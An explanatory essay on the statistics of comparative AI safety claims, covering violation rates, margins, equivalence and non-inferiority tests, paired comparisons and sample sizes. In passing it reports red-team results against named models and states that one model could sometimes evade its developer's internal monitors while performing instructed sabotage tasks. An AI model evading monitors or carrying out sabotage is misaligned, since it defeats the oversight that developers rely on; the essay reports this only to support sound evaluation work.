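# What evidence should back a claim that one AI model is as safe as another

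## What does it mean to say that one model is as safe as another?

A comparative safety claim is a claim that one AI model is at least as safe as a specific other model, called the reference model. The reference model is usually one that people can already use. Developers make such claims when they release a new large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Evaluators and regulators make them when they decide whether a new model needs closer scrutiny than products already in use.

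Many of these claims appear in system cards, the reports in which developers describe a model's tests, risks and safeguards at release. In *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models*, Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues trace system cards back to the model card of 2019, which covered only the model. System cards gradually replaced model cards as developers began to document the product around the model too. OpenAI's card for GPT-3 filled one page in 2020, and its card for GPT-5 filled about 60 in 2025. Khuu and colleagues collected 74 claims from the GPT-5 card and traced them to 22 safety requirements, most of which OpenAI had left implicit. Nine of the 22 compare the model with earlier ones, with requirements such as fewer invented facts, less flattery of the user, and at least equal resistance to attack. Khuu and colleagues word all nine without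 stating an amount.

### How a safety test produces a number

In a basic safety test, a tester sends the model many prompts, and a judge, who may be a person or another AI model, decides whether each response is harmful under a written policy. The violation rate is the share of responses that broke the policy. Some developers instead publish the share that didn't. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a test of this kind, using requests across 16 policy areas and seven languages that plainly broke the company's usage policy. Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response to 94.67% of them, so its violation rate was 5.33%.

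A model could bring that rate to zero by refusing every request. Testers therefore also send harmless requests on sensitive subjects and measure over-refusal, the share that the model wrongly refuses. Fable 5.1 refused none of these in the same configuration.

In red-teaming, testers play the attacker and look for jailbreaks, which are wordings or tricks that get round a model's defences. They usually measure the attack success rate, the share of attempts to obtain harmful behaviour that succeed. For instance, the outside contractor Gray Swan used an automated attacker to try to get answers from Fable 5.1 to 200 harmful or borderline questions, and it obtained useful information on two. Counting each question as one attempt, the attack success rate was 1%.

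The defences are called safeguards, and they come in layers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which covers the GPT-6 Astra model, lists refusals trained into the model, classifiers that screen conversations for abuse, and later detection and disruption of misuse. The deployed system is the model together with the filters, instructions and monitoring around it, and it can behave quite differently from the model alone. It may also contain a second model. Anthropic explained in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer queries to Fable 5 on some risky topics.

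### The six parts of a complete claim

Anthropic's policy experts judged Mythos 5.1 "comparable to Mythos 5 across most policy areas". Mythos and Fable are the company's names for the same underlying model, with looser safeguards on Mythos, so a reader might conclude that Fable 5.1 is as safe as Fable 5. Nobody could check that claim as it stands, because it doesn't specify the harm, the object being compared, the group of users or attackers, the exact reference model, the margin or the level of confidence.

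A claim that one model is as safe as another should first name the harm, because results differ so much between subjects. In tests of single requests with no added instructions, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5 scored within a tenth of a percentage point of each other on child abuse, but Fable 5.1 was more than two points worse on disordered eating.

A safety claim can be about a model's bare weights (the numbers, set by training, that make up the model) or about a deployed system, and the choice can change whether two models count as equally safe. Anthropic ran its general test of harmful requests both ways. Through the programming interface, with no added instructions, Fable 5.1 had a violation rate of 5.33%, compared with 3.06% for Fable 5. On the claude.ai website, where a system prompt of standing instructions precedes each conversation, the rates were 0.47% and 0.46%. The website figures leave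 out the product's live filters and monitoring, so they describe something between the bare model and the full system. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, a position paper, found that companies rarely test both with and without safeguards, and argued that either result alone can mislead.

A model's safety also depends on who is using it, because a curious teenager and a trained hacker pose different risks. A threat model describes who might cause harm and with what access, skill and effort, but many developers leave theirs vague. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticises industry thresholds for often failing to specify whether the assumed attacker is a novice or an expert.

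A safety comparison should state the reference model's version and test date as well as its name. Anthropic warns that its scores for older models differ from those in earlier system cards because it keeps updating its tests. A score for Fable 5 from its launch in June 2026 is therefore not comparable with one for Fable 5.1 from September. Comparing the two requires running both models on the same version of the test, under the same settings.

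The margin is the largest difference that would still count as "as safe", and the tester has to set it before seeing the data. Some margin is unavoidable because even the same weights do not score the same twice. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share weights, gave harmless responses to 96.94% and 97.09% of the general prompts. Developers seldom state a margin. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the next pair of models, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the new biology results fell short of the company's higher risk threshold, but complained that readers could not tell what result would have crossed it.

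The last part of the claim is the level of confidence. Anthropic calls the overall performance of Mythos 5.1 on suicide and self-harm "comparable" to that of Mythos 5. In the long conversations within that test, the new model behaved appropriately 60% of the time and the old one 54%, each plus or minus 14 points. If those are 95% intervals from independent samples, the new model could be anywhere from about 14 points worse to 26 points better, which is weak support for "comparable".

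With all six parts filled in, the vague claim becomes something a tester could confirm or refute:

> Claude Fable 5.1, on claude.ai with its launch system prompt, gives harmful responses at most 0.25 percentage points more often than Claude Fable 5 on claude.ai when ordinary users ask directly, without tricks, for help that Anthropic's usage policy forbids. This holds at 95% confidence, with both models given the same prompts and scored by the same judge.

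The quarter-point margin is an illustration, as Anthropic did not set one. At Fable 5's rate of 0.46%, it would let harmful responses rise by about half. Statistical methods can't determine whether that increase is tolerable, because that is a judgement about harm. The measured gap was 0.01 percentage points on the website, far inside the margin, but 2.27 points through the bare programming interface, nine times the margin.

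### Capability, behaviour and safeguards

The running example concerns what a model tends to do when someone asks. People often use "safe" without distinguishing this from what a model is able to do or how well its safeguards hold when someone tries to defeat them.

Anthropic's results for the same pair of models differ along these lines. Mythos 5.1 turned known crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks in 245 of 250 trials, compared with 221 for Mythos 5, so the newer model is the more capable attacker. The newer model did somewhat better in an automated audit of misaligned behaviour (conduct that departs from what its developers intend). The safeguards of Fable 5.1 held about as well as those of Fable 5 against an automated attacker that could retry and change tactics. Equal safeguards do not give equal protection in that case, because an attacker who gets past those of Fable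 5.1 reaches a more capable model.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra shows an even wider spread of results. Astra is the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level of cyber capability, meaning that with the right tools and access it can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It also refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it drew roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. Yet Astra is harder to monitor. It has more control over its written reasoning, and it could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers told it to carry out certain sabotage tasks. These results have no common unit, so they can't be added up. A company choosing a coding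 assistant might reasonably call Astra safer than Sol, while an official worried about attackers stealing the weights and running them without OpenAI's outer safeguards might call it more dangerous.

### Better, equivalent or no worse

Statisticians distinguish three claims that people conflate in everyday speech. Superiority means the new model is safer than the reference model. OpenAI's statement about Astra and jailbreaks is a superiority claim. Equivalence means the true difference between the models is within the margin in either direction. Non-inferiority means the new model is not less safe by more than the margin, and it may be much safer.

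"As safe as" usually means non-inferiority, since few people would object to a model for being too safe. The running example is a claim of this kind. Equivalence suits quantities where a shift in either direction is a problem, such as a refusal rate. A lower rate may let harm through, and a higher one may deny people legitimate help.

A small observed difference does not establish either claim, because the formal tests require the data to rule out a difference as large as the margin. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) compares two ways of evaluating contract bids, one with two human assessors and one with a human and an AI system. Across 200 synthetic cases, the human-AI pair's rate of inconsistent decisions was 0.2% lower, and the paper concludes that it is no worse and slightly better. But 0.2% of 200 is less than one case, and chance could easily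 produce such a gap in either direction. The gap alone cannot support "no worse" until someone says how much worse would matter.

### Four baselines

The bid-evaluation case compares an AI system with people, but a comparison can use other baselines. Researchers call the risk a model adds over a stated baseline its marginal risk. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) describes four baselines in use.

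Human performance is a suitable baseline for a model that takes over a task people already do, provided someone has properly measured how well people do it. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that human baselines need more rigour and openness before such comparisons mean much.

A second baseline is an earlier state of the world. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to use it. Analysts break a harmful scenario into steps and estimate each step as if language models did not exist, using historical rates, incident reports and expert review. They then estimate the scenario again with the models included. The method fits cybercrime better than loss of control over an AI system, which has no earlier rate to start from.

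The most convenient baseline is the developer's own previous model, because the developer has both models and can run the same test on each. A competitor's model is harder to use because outsiders see only part of its safeguards. Williams and colleagues nonetheless found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred to competitors' models as a baseline, explicitly or implicitly, and that some of those frameworks let the developer relax its own safeguards on that basis. Williams and colleagues call the practice unusual, and doubt that an aviation company could persuade a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

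How risky a model looks depends on the baseline it is compared with. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that a downloadable model adds little risk if it only repeats what cheap and accessible tools already offer, but notes that most evaluations don't make this comparison systematically. The same model might add a great deal of risk compared with the technology of 2023. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers were inconsistent about which of these two kinds of baseline they used.

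### What relative risk leaves out

Relative risk is popular because absolute risk is hard to measure. Catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances, and there is little evidence from which to estimate their probability. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) point out in *MARIA* that even for everyday systems, the truth may not be known until late, if ever, and they propose comparing a new system with the one it would replace.

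A simple formula shows what a comparison gains. Let the expected harm from a model be

H = n × v × h

where n is the number of harmful requests it receives, v its violation rate and h the average harm that follows from one harmful response. Nobody knows h with any precision. If n and h are the same for both models, though, they cancel, and the ratio of the two harms is just the ratio of the two violation rates, which a tester can measure.

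Two models with the same violation rate often cause different amounts of harm. At a rate of 0.47%, a model that receives 100,000 harmful requests a month gives 470 harmful responses, and one that receives ten million gives 47,000. Williams and colleagues make this point about accidents such as bad health advice, which probably increase with the number of users. The harm per response can also differ, since a more capable model may give more useful help to a criminal. And if the reference model was itself too dangerous, a model that is only as safe as the reference is too dangerous as well.

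Risks can also combine across models. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of causing a loss of control, the chance that at least one does is nearly 2%. People can use models together, too. When the contractor Trajectory Labs attacked Fable 5.1 for Anthropic, four of its sessions produced a working exploit, and in each one a weaker second model supplied critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well unaided, but testing each model separately would miss any case where two models together achieve more than either does alone.

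The effect of the last omission builds up over time. Suppose a developer compares each release with the previous one and allows the quarter-point margin each time. Starting from 0.46%, the violation rate could reach 2.46% after eight releases, more than five times the original, even if every claim of non-inferiority were true. Williams and colleagues describe a similar "boiling frog" effect across the industry, in which several companies each accept a small increase and nobody tracks the total. A developer can guard against its own drift by testing each release against both the previous release and one fixed early model.

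## How can sameness be tested, rather than difference?

To confirm that one model is at most 0.25 percentage points worse than another, a tester needs a method that can show that the difference is small. The significance tests that most people learn first are designed to detect differences. Failing to detect one does not show that the models are the same, though testers may be tempted to report it that way.

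### Why "no significant difference" does not show equality

An ordinary significance test assumes that both models have the same true violation rate. It yields a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as significant. A higher value means the data are compatible with equal rates, but they may be just as compatible with a large gap.

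Suppose a tester sends 20 prompts to each of two models, and one model breaks the policy once while the other breaks it four times. An exact test gives a p-value of 0.34, so the difference is not significant, even though one model fails four times as often. A developer who wanted a non-significant result could get one by running a smaller test.

Safety studies can mistake the lack of a significant difference for evidence of sameness. *Scam2Prompt* (2025), an audit of how often language models produce malicious code, calls Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-Coder "statistically indistinguishable" because a test found no significant difference. The difference between Qwen3-Coder and DeepSeek-Chat-V3.1 also fell short of significance, but that result corresponds to a p-value of about 0.06, which is little evidence that the two models are equally safe.

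*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) audited 16 published claims that a compressed model (a cheaper copy of a larger one) performs as well as the original. None stated a numerical margin in advance, and five gave too little information to be assessed numerically. Singh objects that readers cannot check the claims, but does not call any of them false.

### The equivalence test, step by step

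The standard equivalence test, two one-sided tests (TOST), "shifts the burden of proof" (*The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, 2026). The tester assumes that the models differ by at least the margin and rejects that assumption only if the data rule it out.

Let p_N be the observed violation rate of the new model and p_R that of the reference model, on n_N and n_R prompts. The observed difference is d = p_N − p_R, so a positive d means that the new model did worse. The standard error, which measures how much d would vary by chance from one test to the next, is

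SE = √[ p_N(1 − p_N)/n_N + p_R(1 − p_R)/n_R ]

Let D be the true difference and m the margin. The tester has to reject two null hypotheses:

- "Too much worse": D ≥ m. The data reject it at the 5% level if (m − d)/SE is greater than 1.645.
- "Too much better": D ≤ −m. The data reject it at the 5% level if (d + m)/SE is greater than 1.645.

The models count as equivalent only if both null hypotheses are rejected, so the overall p-value is the larger of the two. Running two tests requires no correction, because the true difference cannot lie beyond both ends of the margin at once.

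The tester can reach the same answer more quickly by calculating the 90% confidence interval, d ± 1.645 × SE, and declaring equivalence if the whole interval lies between −m and +m. The interval is 90% because each of the two tests allows a 5% chance of error, so 5% is cut from each end.

Suppose the margin is 2 percentage points, the reference model violates the policy on 4% of prompts, and the new model violates it on 5%. The table compares the results when these rates come from 400 prompts per model and when they come from 4,000.

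| | 400 prompts per model | 4,000 prompts per model |
|---|---|---|
| Violations, reference and new | 16 and 20 | 160 and 200 |
| Standard error | 1.47 points | 0.46 points |
| p-value for "no difference" | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| p-value for "too much worse" | 0.25 | 0.015 |
| p-value for "too much better" | 0.02 | below 0.001 |
| 90% interval for the difference | −1.4 to 3.4 points | 0.2 to 1.8 points |

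With 400 prompts, the data establish neither a difference nor equivalence. The new model could be slightly safer than the reference or more than 3 points worse, and the right conclusion is that the test was too small. (How many prompts a test needs is the subject of the next section.)

With 4,000 prompts, the difference between the models is statistically significant, yet the models also count as equivalent. The interval excludes zero, so the new model is almost certainly a little worse. It also excludes 2 points, the smallest difference the tester had decided would matter, so the new model is not worse by that much.

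For non-inferiority, the tester drops the "too much better" hypothesis and checks only that the upper end of the interval is below m. The 5% error rate applies to a single limit, so the tester can state the result with 95% confidence. A model can pass this test and fail the equivalence test. For example, if the new model had violated the policy on 3% of 400 prompts, against 4% for the reference, the interval would run from −3.1 to 1.1 points. That rules out "2 points worse" but not "2 points better", which is enough to support "as safe as" in the usual sense.

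Drug regulators normally ask for a stricter 95% interval, which cuts the chance of a false pass from 5% to 2.5%. In the example with 4,000 prompts, that interval runs from 0.1 to 1.9 points, so the new model would still pass.

### Where the margin comes from

All these verdicts depend on the 2-point margin, and a slightly different margin can reverse them. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared ten pairs of language model variants by their prediction error. Five of the pairs were equivalent at a margin of 0.02, and all ten were at 0.03.

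Language model researchers often justify a margin by showing that it is small compared with some other difference. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used a margin of 5 points to compare eight leading models, because the gap between them and the next group was 30 to 48 points. The translation study used 3 points on a 100-point scale, which is less than the typical disagreement between human raters. This reasoning is sensible for judging whether a difference in quality is noticeable, but a safety margin has to be based on how much additional harm people should accept.

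The tester must also choose whether to set the margin as an absolute difference or a ratio. A margin of 2 points would allow a violation rate of 4% to rise to 6%, a 50% increase. Fable 5's rate on the claude.ai website is 0.46%, so the same margin would allow it to rise more than fivefold. A ratio margin of 1.5 would allow the 4% rate to rise to 6% and the 0.46% rate to rise to 0.69%. Ratios therefore suit low base rates better, although they are harder to estimate when there are few violations. They can also show that a change that looks small in points is proportionally large. In the example with 4,000 prompts, the 90% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from about 1.05 to 1.48, so the model judged equivalent may produce nearly 50% more harmful responses.

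Medicine has the longest experience with choosing a margin. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which writes common guidelines for drug regulators, requires developers to fix the margin before a trial and to base it on both statistical reasoning and clinical judgement. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) applies this by defining two margins. M1 is the whole benefit the existing drug is known to have over a placebo, and M2 is the largest part of that benefit that doctors would be willing to lose.

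The FDA used this method to evaluate reteplase, a drug that dissolves clots after a heart attack. In earlier trials, the older drug streptokinase had lowered the death rate by 2.6 percentage points compared with a placebo. The FDA used the lower end of the 95% interval, 2.1 points, as M1, the benefit it assumed streptokinase had. It judged that a new drug should keep at least half of that benefit, so M2, the largest acceptable increase in the death rate, was 1.05 points. The reteplase trial ruled out an increase that large, and the FDA approved the drug.

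As general care improved, fewer heart attack patients died even without these drugs, so a fixed number of percentage points no longer represented the same share of the benefit. For a later drug, tenecteplase, the FDA used a ratio, allowing deaths to be at most 1.14 times as frequent as with the comparison drug. The upper confidence limit in the trial was 1.104.

AI developers can't copy this method directly. The FDA guidance covers whether a drug works, and it expressly excludes the use of non-inferiority trials to assess safety. Setting the margin as a fraction of the known benefit can also allow too large a loss. Suppose a model without any safeguards violates a policy on 60% of prompts and the reference model on 4%. The safeguards reduce violations by 56 percentage points, so a margin of half that benefit would be 28 points, which is too large to accept. A draft of the European Medicines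 Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) makes the same point about drugs, that a large benefit over placebo does not make a large loss acceptable.

The European draft does cover safety comparisons, and its approach is closer to what AI testing needs. The margin should represent an acceptable increase in risk, and the developer should justify it by what that increase would mean for patients. The draft also calls it bad practice to choose a margin because a trial of feasible size can meet it. If the trial is too small to exclude an important difference, the developer should admit that.

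Developers may want a wider margin for a model that is more useful than its predecessor. The FDA allows something similar when a new drug has shown an important advantage, such as fewer side effects. The European draft tells drug developers to demonstrate the advantage separately and leave the trade-off to the overall assessment. It does not let them widen the margin in advance because of advantages they only expect. The European approach is better for AI because it keeps a model that is less safe but worth the trade-off from being described as equally safe.

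### Could the test have found a difference?

Two models can get similar scores because they are equally safe or because the test cannot distinguish between them. If every prompt is so crude that any model would refuse it, a well-protected model and a badly protected one will both score close to 100%.

Drug regulators call a trial's ability to detect a real difference "assay sensitivity". US regulations have required companies to address it since 1985, because similar results may mean that both drugs worked or that neither did. Most drug trials of this kind cannot check it directly, because that would require a placebo group. E10, the ICH guideline on control groups, says that a placebo is generally inappropriate when an existing treatment prevents death or irreversible harm. Companies therefore have to use earlier trials to argue that the comparison drug must have worked in the new trial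 too.

Sloppy work usually hides differences, which makes a trial that looks for a difference fail but can make a non-inferiority trial pass. For example, if a judge misses half of all violations by both models, true rates of 4% and 8% are measured as 2% and 4%, and the gap shrinks from 4 points to 2.

AI testers have an advantage here because they can include a control they know to be unsafe without harming a patient. They can run the same prompts on a model with its safeguards removed, or on an older model with a known weakness. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, used a control of this kind in a study of whether language models can report changes that a researcher makes to their internal processing. Eight models did no better than chance, and an equivalence test showed that any ability they had was tiny. Ferrara then trained one model to make such reports and tested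 it with the same procedure. The trained model correctly identified all 100 runs with a change and all 100 without one, which showed that the procedure could detect the ability.

The most informative control in a safety comparison would be a model only slightly less safe than the margin allows. A test that can distinguish a heavily guarded model from an unguarded one might still miss a difference of 2 points.

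### When both models answer the same prompts

The calculations so far treat the two sets of responses as independent samples. But testers usually send the same prompts to both models, and they can get a more precise answer by comparing the responses in pairs. Some prompts are harder to handle safely than others, and in a paired comparison both models get the same mix.

A paired analysis looks at the prompts on which the models disagree. Let b be the number on which only the new model violated the policy, and c the number on which only the reference model did. Prompts on which both or neither violated it contribute nothing to the difference, which is simply

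d = (b − c)/n

McNemar's test is the usual significance test for such data. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) gives its formula as

χ² = (b − c)²/(b + c)

A test statistic above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. When the models disagree on only a few prompts, an exact version of the test is more reliable. *FutureBench* (2026), which tests whether models adopt false answers from a text they are given, uses the exact version on 902 shared questions and also reports the paired difference.

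McNemar's test still looks for a difference, so a result that is not significant does not establish equivalence. (The *Scam2Prompt* comparisons used this test.) For an equivalence test, the tester applies the 90% rule as before but replaces the standard error with the paired one:

SE = √[ b + c − (b − c)²/n ] / n

In the earlier example with 400 prompts, the reference model had 16 violations and the new one had 20. If both models failed on the same 12 prompts, then b = 8 and c = 4, and pairing narrows the interval from between −1.4 and 3.4 points to between −0.4 and 2.4. The new model still does not pass at 2 points, but it comes much closer with no additional prompts. Pairing would have gained nothing if the two models had failed on entirely different prompts.

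The disagreements are also worth publishing because two models can have the same accuracy but get different questions right. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals on general ability tests. In 145 of them, the two versions had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those 145 they got different questions right. In one of Singh's experiments, two compressed versions of a model scored within 0.58 points of each other on mathematics problems, but 9.1% of answers changed from right to wrong from one version to the other, and 8.5% changed from wrong to right.

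The same can happen with safety. A new model might stop insulting people and start explaining how to make poisons without changing its overall violation rate. An equivalence test on that rate cannot detect this, but a list of the prompts on which the models' results differ would show it.

### Equivalence tests in AI safety research

Few safety studies use equivalence tests. The largest recent example is *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026). It compares each model with itself under different conditions. A release comparison would compare two different models, but the statistical problem is the same. A scaffold is software that organises how a model works on a task. Gringras ran six models on four benchmarks, first directly and then inside three scaffolds. ReAct lets a model alternate between reasoning and using simple tools. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises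 the first answer. Map-reduce breaks each question into parts and combines the results.

The benchmarks covered social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and the balance between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Gringras publicly registered a margin of ±2 points before collecting the data, and analysed 60,112 responses.

Averaged over all models and benchmarks, ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered the share of safe responses by 0.8 points, with 90% intervals of 0.3 to 1.2 and 0.3 to 1.4 respectively. Both effects were statistically significant but within the margin, as in the worked example with 4,000 prompts. Map-reduce lowered the share by 7.3 points, far outside the margin.

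The result changed when Gringras tested each scaffold on each benchmark separately. Only 4 of the 12 comparisons with direct use showed equivalence: ReAct on bias, truthfulness and sycophancy, and the multi-agent scaffold on refusals. The other eight failed for more than one reason. Map-reduce lowered truthfulness by 19.3 points, a clear loss. The multi-agent scaffold raised truthfulness by 4.1 points, which was too large an improvement to count as equivalent. It would easily have passed a non-inferiority test.

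Averages also hid differences between models. Under the multi-agent scaffold, GPT-5.2's overall score fell by 3.9 points and Llama 4's rose by 3.8. Each change is nearly twice the margin, yet the pooled result was equivalent. On sycophancy, Claude Opus 4.6 did worse by 16.8 points under map-reduce and Llama 4 did better by 18.8, but the average across models barely changed. A developer who claims equivalence for a pooled safety score should therefore also show the result and margin for each type of harm.

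Kadadekar (2026), in *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero*, used a margin of 3 points to study speculative decoding, which makes models respond faster by having a small draft model propose the next words and a larger model check them. Kadadekar wanted to know whether an unsafe draft model could influence the final answer. The main experiment compared the larger model's answers with and without a draft model, using three pairs of models and 953 prompts. All runs used a temperature of zero, at which a model always picks its most likely next word.

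Of 27 equivalence tests, 25 passed. The other two compared scores on tests of general ability where both versions scored 100%. The observed difference and the estimated standard error were both zero, and the usual formula doesn't work when the standard error is zero. Safety testers will have the same problem whenever neither model breaks the policy at all.

The study's strongest evidence is more direct than its equivalence tests. Under the strict checking method, 90.66% of the paired outputs were identical character for character, and an automatic classifier disagreed on whether the two answers were safe in only ten of the 2,859 pairs. Kadadekar also trained a draft model to prefer harmful answers, and the final text did not change in any of 4,006 samples.

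Some of the statistics are weaker. The main experiment could reliably detect only differences of 7.4 to 8.3 points for each model pair, more than twice the margin. Kadadekar also used a second criterion, a limit on effect size, but acknowledges choosing the limit after seeing the data. One reported pass also does not fit the 90% rule. When Kadadekar changed the calculations' numerical format, one model pair's score on jailbreak prompts moved 2.7 points, and Kadadekar reports this as equivalent at 3 points. The pair had 4,006 samples in that part of the study, across several tasks. Even if all of them had been jailbreak prompts and every changed answer had moved in the same direction, the interval would have reached about 3.1 points, which is outside the margin. The pass probably means only that the observed difference was smaller than the margin, and checking that is not an equivalence test.

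### Reporting the tightest margin the data support

Because margins are hard to justify, *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (Koobs and Koning, 2026) proposes that researchers report the smallest margin at which their data would pass, instead of fixing one in advance. In the worked example, a tester with 400 prompts would report with 95% confidence that the new model is less than 3.4 points worse than the reference. A tester with 4,000 prompts would report that it is less than 1.8 points worse. For non-inferiority, this number is the upper end of the 90% interval.

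Their main argument is that the number is more useful to whoever has to make a decision. A pass at 2 points helps only those for whom 2 points is the right limit. If harm increases steadily with the violation rate, a bound on the rate is also a bound on the harm. A company that expects 100,000 harmful requests a month could calculate from the larger test that the new model would give at most about 1,800 more harmful responses than the old one. Another company or a regulator could do the same calculation with its own figures. Koobs and Koning accept that a fixed margin is enough when the consequences depend on one threshold. They suspect this is rare, because otherwise margins would be easier to choose.

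The idea of taking the margin from the data goes back to the 1970s. Ng argued in 2003 that if someone repeated the experiment exactly, the result would meet the same margin only about half the time, so the method was suitable for exploration but not for confirmation. Campbell and Gustafson pointed out in 2021 that a margin taken from the data is guaranteed to pass, so passing it can't count as a test. The European Medicines Agency also objects, saying that drawing conclusions from the observed interval amounts to repeating the test with smaller and smaller margins until it fails.

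Koobs and Koning reply that these objections assume the aim is a yes-or-no verdict. The bound is guaranteed to lie above the true difference in at least 95% of experiments, provided the tester chooses the confidence level before seeing the data. Trying several levels and picking the most attractive result voids that guarantee, unless the tester uses the more elaborate method they develop for this purpose.

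Whether a margin must be fixed in advance depends on the claim. "At most 1.8 points worse, with 95% confidence" is a sound statement with or without a preset margin. "As safe as the reference model" is not sound without one, because every dataset would pass at some margin, including the test with 400 prompts. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a study of replacing one AI judge with another, reports the tightest margins as limits on how large an effect could be, and treats a result as inconclusive when the limit is too wide to be useful. A developer who wants to say "as safe as" needs a margin chosen in advance, but can also publish the tightest margin so that readers with a different tolerance for harm can judge for themselves.

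## How many test cases are enough?

In the worked example with a 2-point margin, the comparison was inconclusive with 400 prompts per model but gave a clear answer with 4,000. A tester can calculate how many prompts a comparison needs before starting it.

### Calculating the number in advance

The number of test cases required depends on the expected violation rates, the margin, the acceptable risk of a false pass, and the power. Power is the probability that the new model passes if it is as safe as the reference model. Suppose both models have a true violation rate of 5%, the margin is 2 points, the risk of a false pass is 5%, and the power is 80%, a common choice.

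The new model passes a non-inferiority test if the observed difference d plus 1.645 standard errors is below the margin m. When the true rates are equal, d varies around zero and stays below 0.842 standard errors in 80% of tests. The power is therefore 80% when

m = (1.645 + 0.842) × SE

With n prompts per model and the same rate p for both, SE is √[2p(1 − p)/n]. Solving for n gives

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2p(1 − p)/m²

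In the example, this is 6.18 × 0.095/0.0004, or about 1,470 prompts per model. Full equivalence takes more prompts because d must be far enough from both ends of the margin. A 10% chance of failing at each end leaves 80% power, so 1.282 replaces 0.842 and the number rises to about 2,030 per model.

Because the formula squares the margin, halving the margin quadruples the number of prompts:

| Margin, at a 5% violation rate | Prompts per model, non-inferiority | Prompts per model, equivalence |
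|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 235 | 325 |
| 2 points | 1,470 | 2,030 |
| 1 point | 5,870 | 8,140 |
| 0.5 points | 23,500 | 32,500 |
| 0.25 points | 94,000 | 130,000 |

Fewer prompts are needed for the same margin when the violation rate is lower. Showing that Fable 5.1 is at most 0.25 percentage points worse than Fable 5 on claude.ai, where the rate is about 0.46%, would take about 9,060 prompts per model.

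The number of prompts needed also depends heavily on the assumption that the models are equally safe. If the new model's true rate is 6%, it is within the 2-point margin, but the tester needs about 6,420 prompts per model to show it. If its true rate is 4%, about 590 are enough. A developer who has improved a model therefore needs far fewer prompts to show that it is no worse.

Pairing, which means testing both models on the same prompts, also reduces the number needed. If half of each model's violations occur on prompts where the other model also fails, about 770 shared prompts are enough, instead of the 1,470. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a general formula for paired tests. In its example, detecting a 3-point difference in accuracy with 80% power takes 969 questions.

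Many published tests are too small to compare two models' safety reliably. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examined eight widely used test sets with 250 to 2,100 items each. If one model violates a policy on 1% of prompts and another on 0.5%, none of the eight has an 80% chance of detecting the difference. HarmBench, with 400 items, has a 19% chance. An 80% chance would require 3,679 prompts per model. Equivalence tests can also be too small. *When Top-k Truncation Is Not the Bottleneck* reports three equivalence tests on 198 questions, with margins set in advance, and all three were inconclusive.

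### When the count is zero or close to it

The Clopper-Pearson method works even when a model never fails and the usual standard error is zero, because it starts directly from the probabilities of each possible count. If the true violation rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

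If a model has no failures in 50 prompts, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 5.8%. By the same method, Kaur calculates a bound of 0.57% for no failures in 520 prompts and 0.14% for none in 2,100. For n prompts without a failure, the rule of three approximates the bound as 3/n, which gives 6% for 50 prompts.

When a test finds a few failures, the upper bound on the true failure rate is the rate at which there would be a 5% chance of seeing that many failures or fewer. The automated attacker got useful information from Fable 5.1 on two of 200 questions, a measured success rate of 1%, but the true rate could be as high as 3.1%.

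If a new model has no failures in testing, that result can support a comparison even without data on the reference model. The reference model's failure rate cannot be below zero, so the new model's rate can exceed it by no more than the upper bound on the new model's rate. After 149 prompts without a failure, that bound is 2%, so the new model passes a non-inferiority test with a margin of 2 percentage points. But if the reference model's true failure rate is 0.1%, the new model could still be 20 times as likely to fail.

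Small samples make the usual confidence intervals unreliable even when a test finds some failures. The formulas for these intervals rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of tests with known true scores. With 100 questions, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true score 92.5% of the time, averaged over true scores from 0% to 100%. At a true violation rate of 5%, they contain it only about 88% of the time.

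For a single rate, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, a better approximation for proportions, or a Bayesian interval. They consider Clopper-Pearson intervals safe but wider than necessary. To compare two models on little data, they prefer Bayesian methods, which start from a prior (a distribution of plausible rates before the test) and update it with the results. These methods also give the probability that one model is worse than the other, which an ordinary confidence interval does not.

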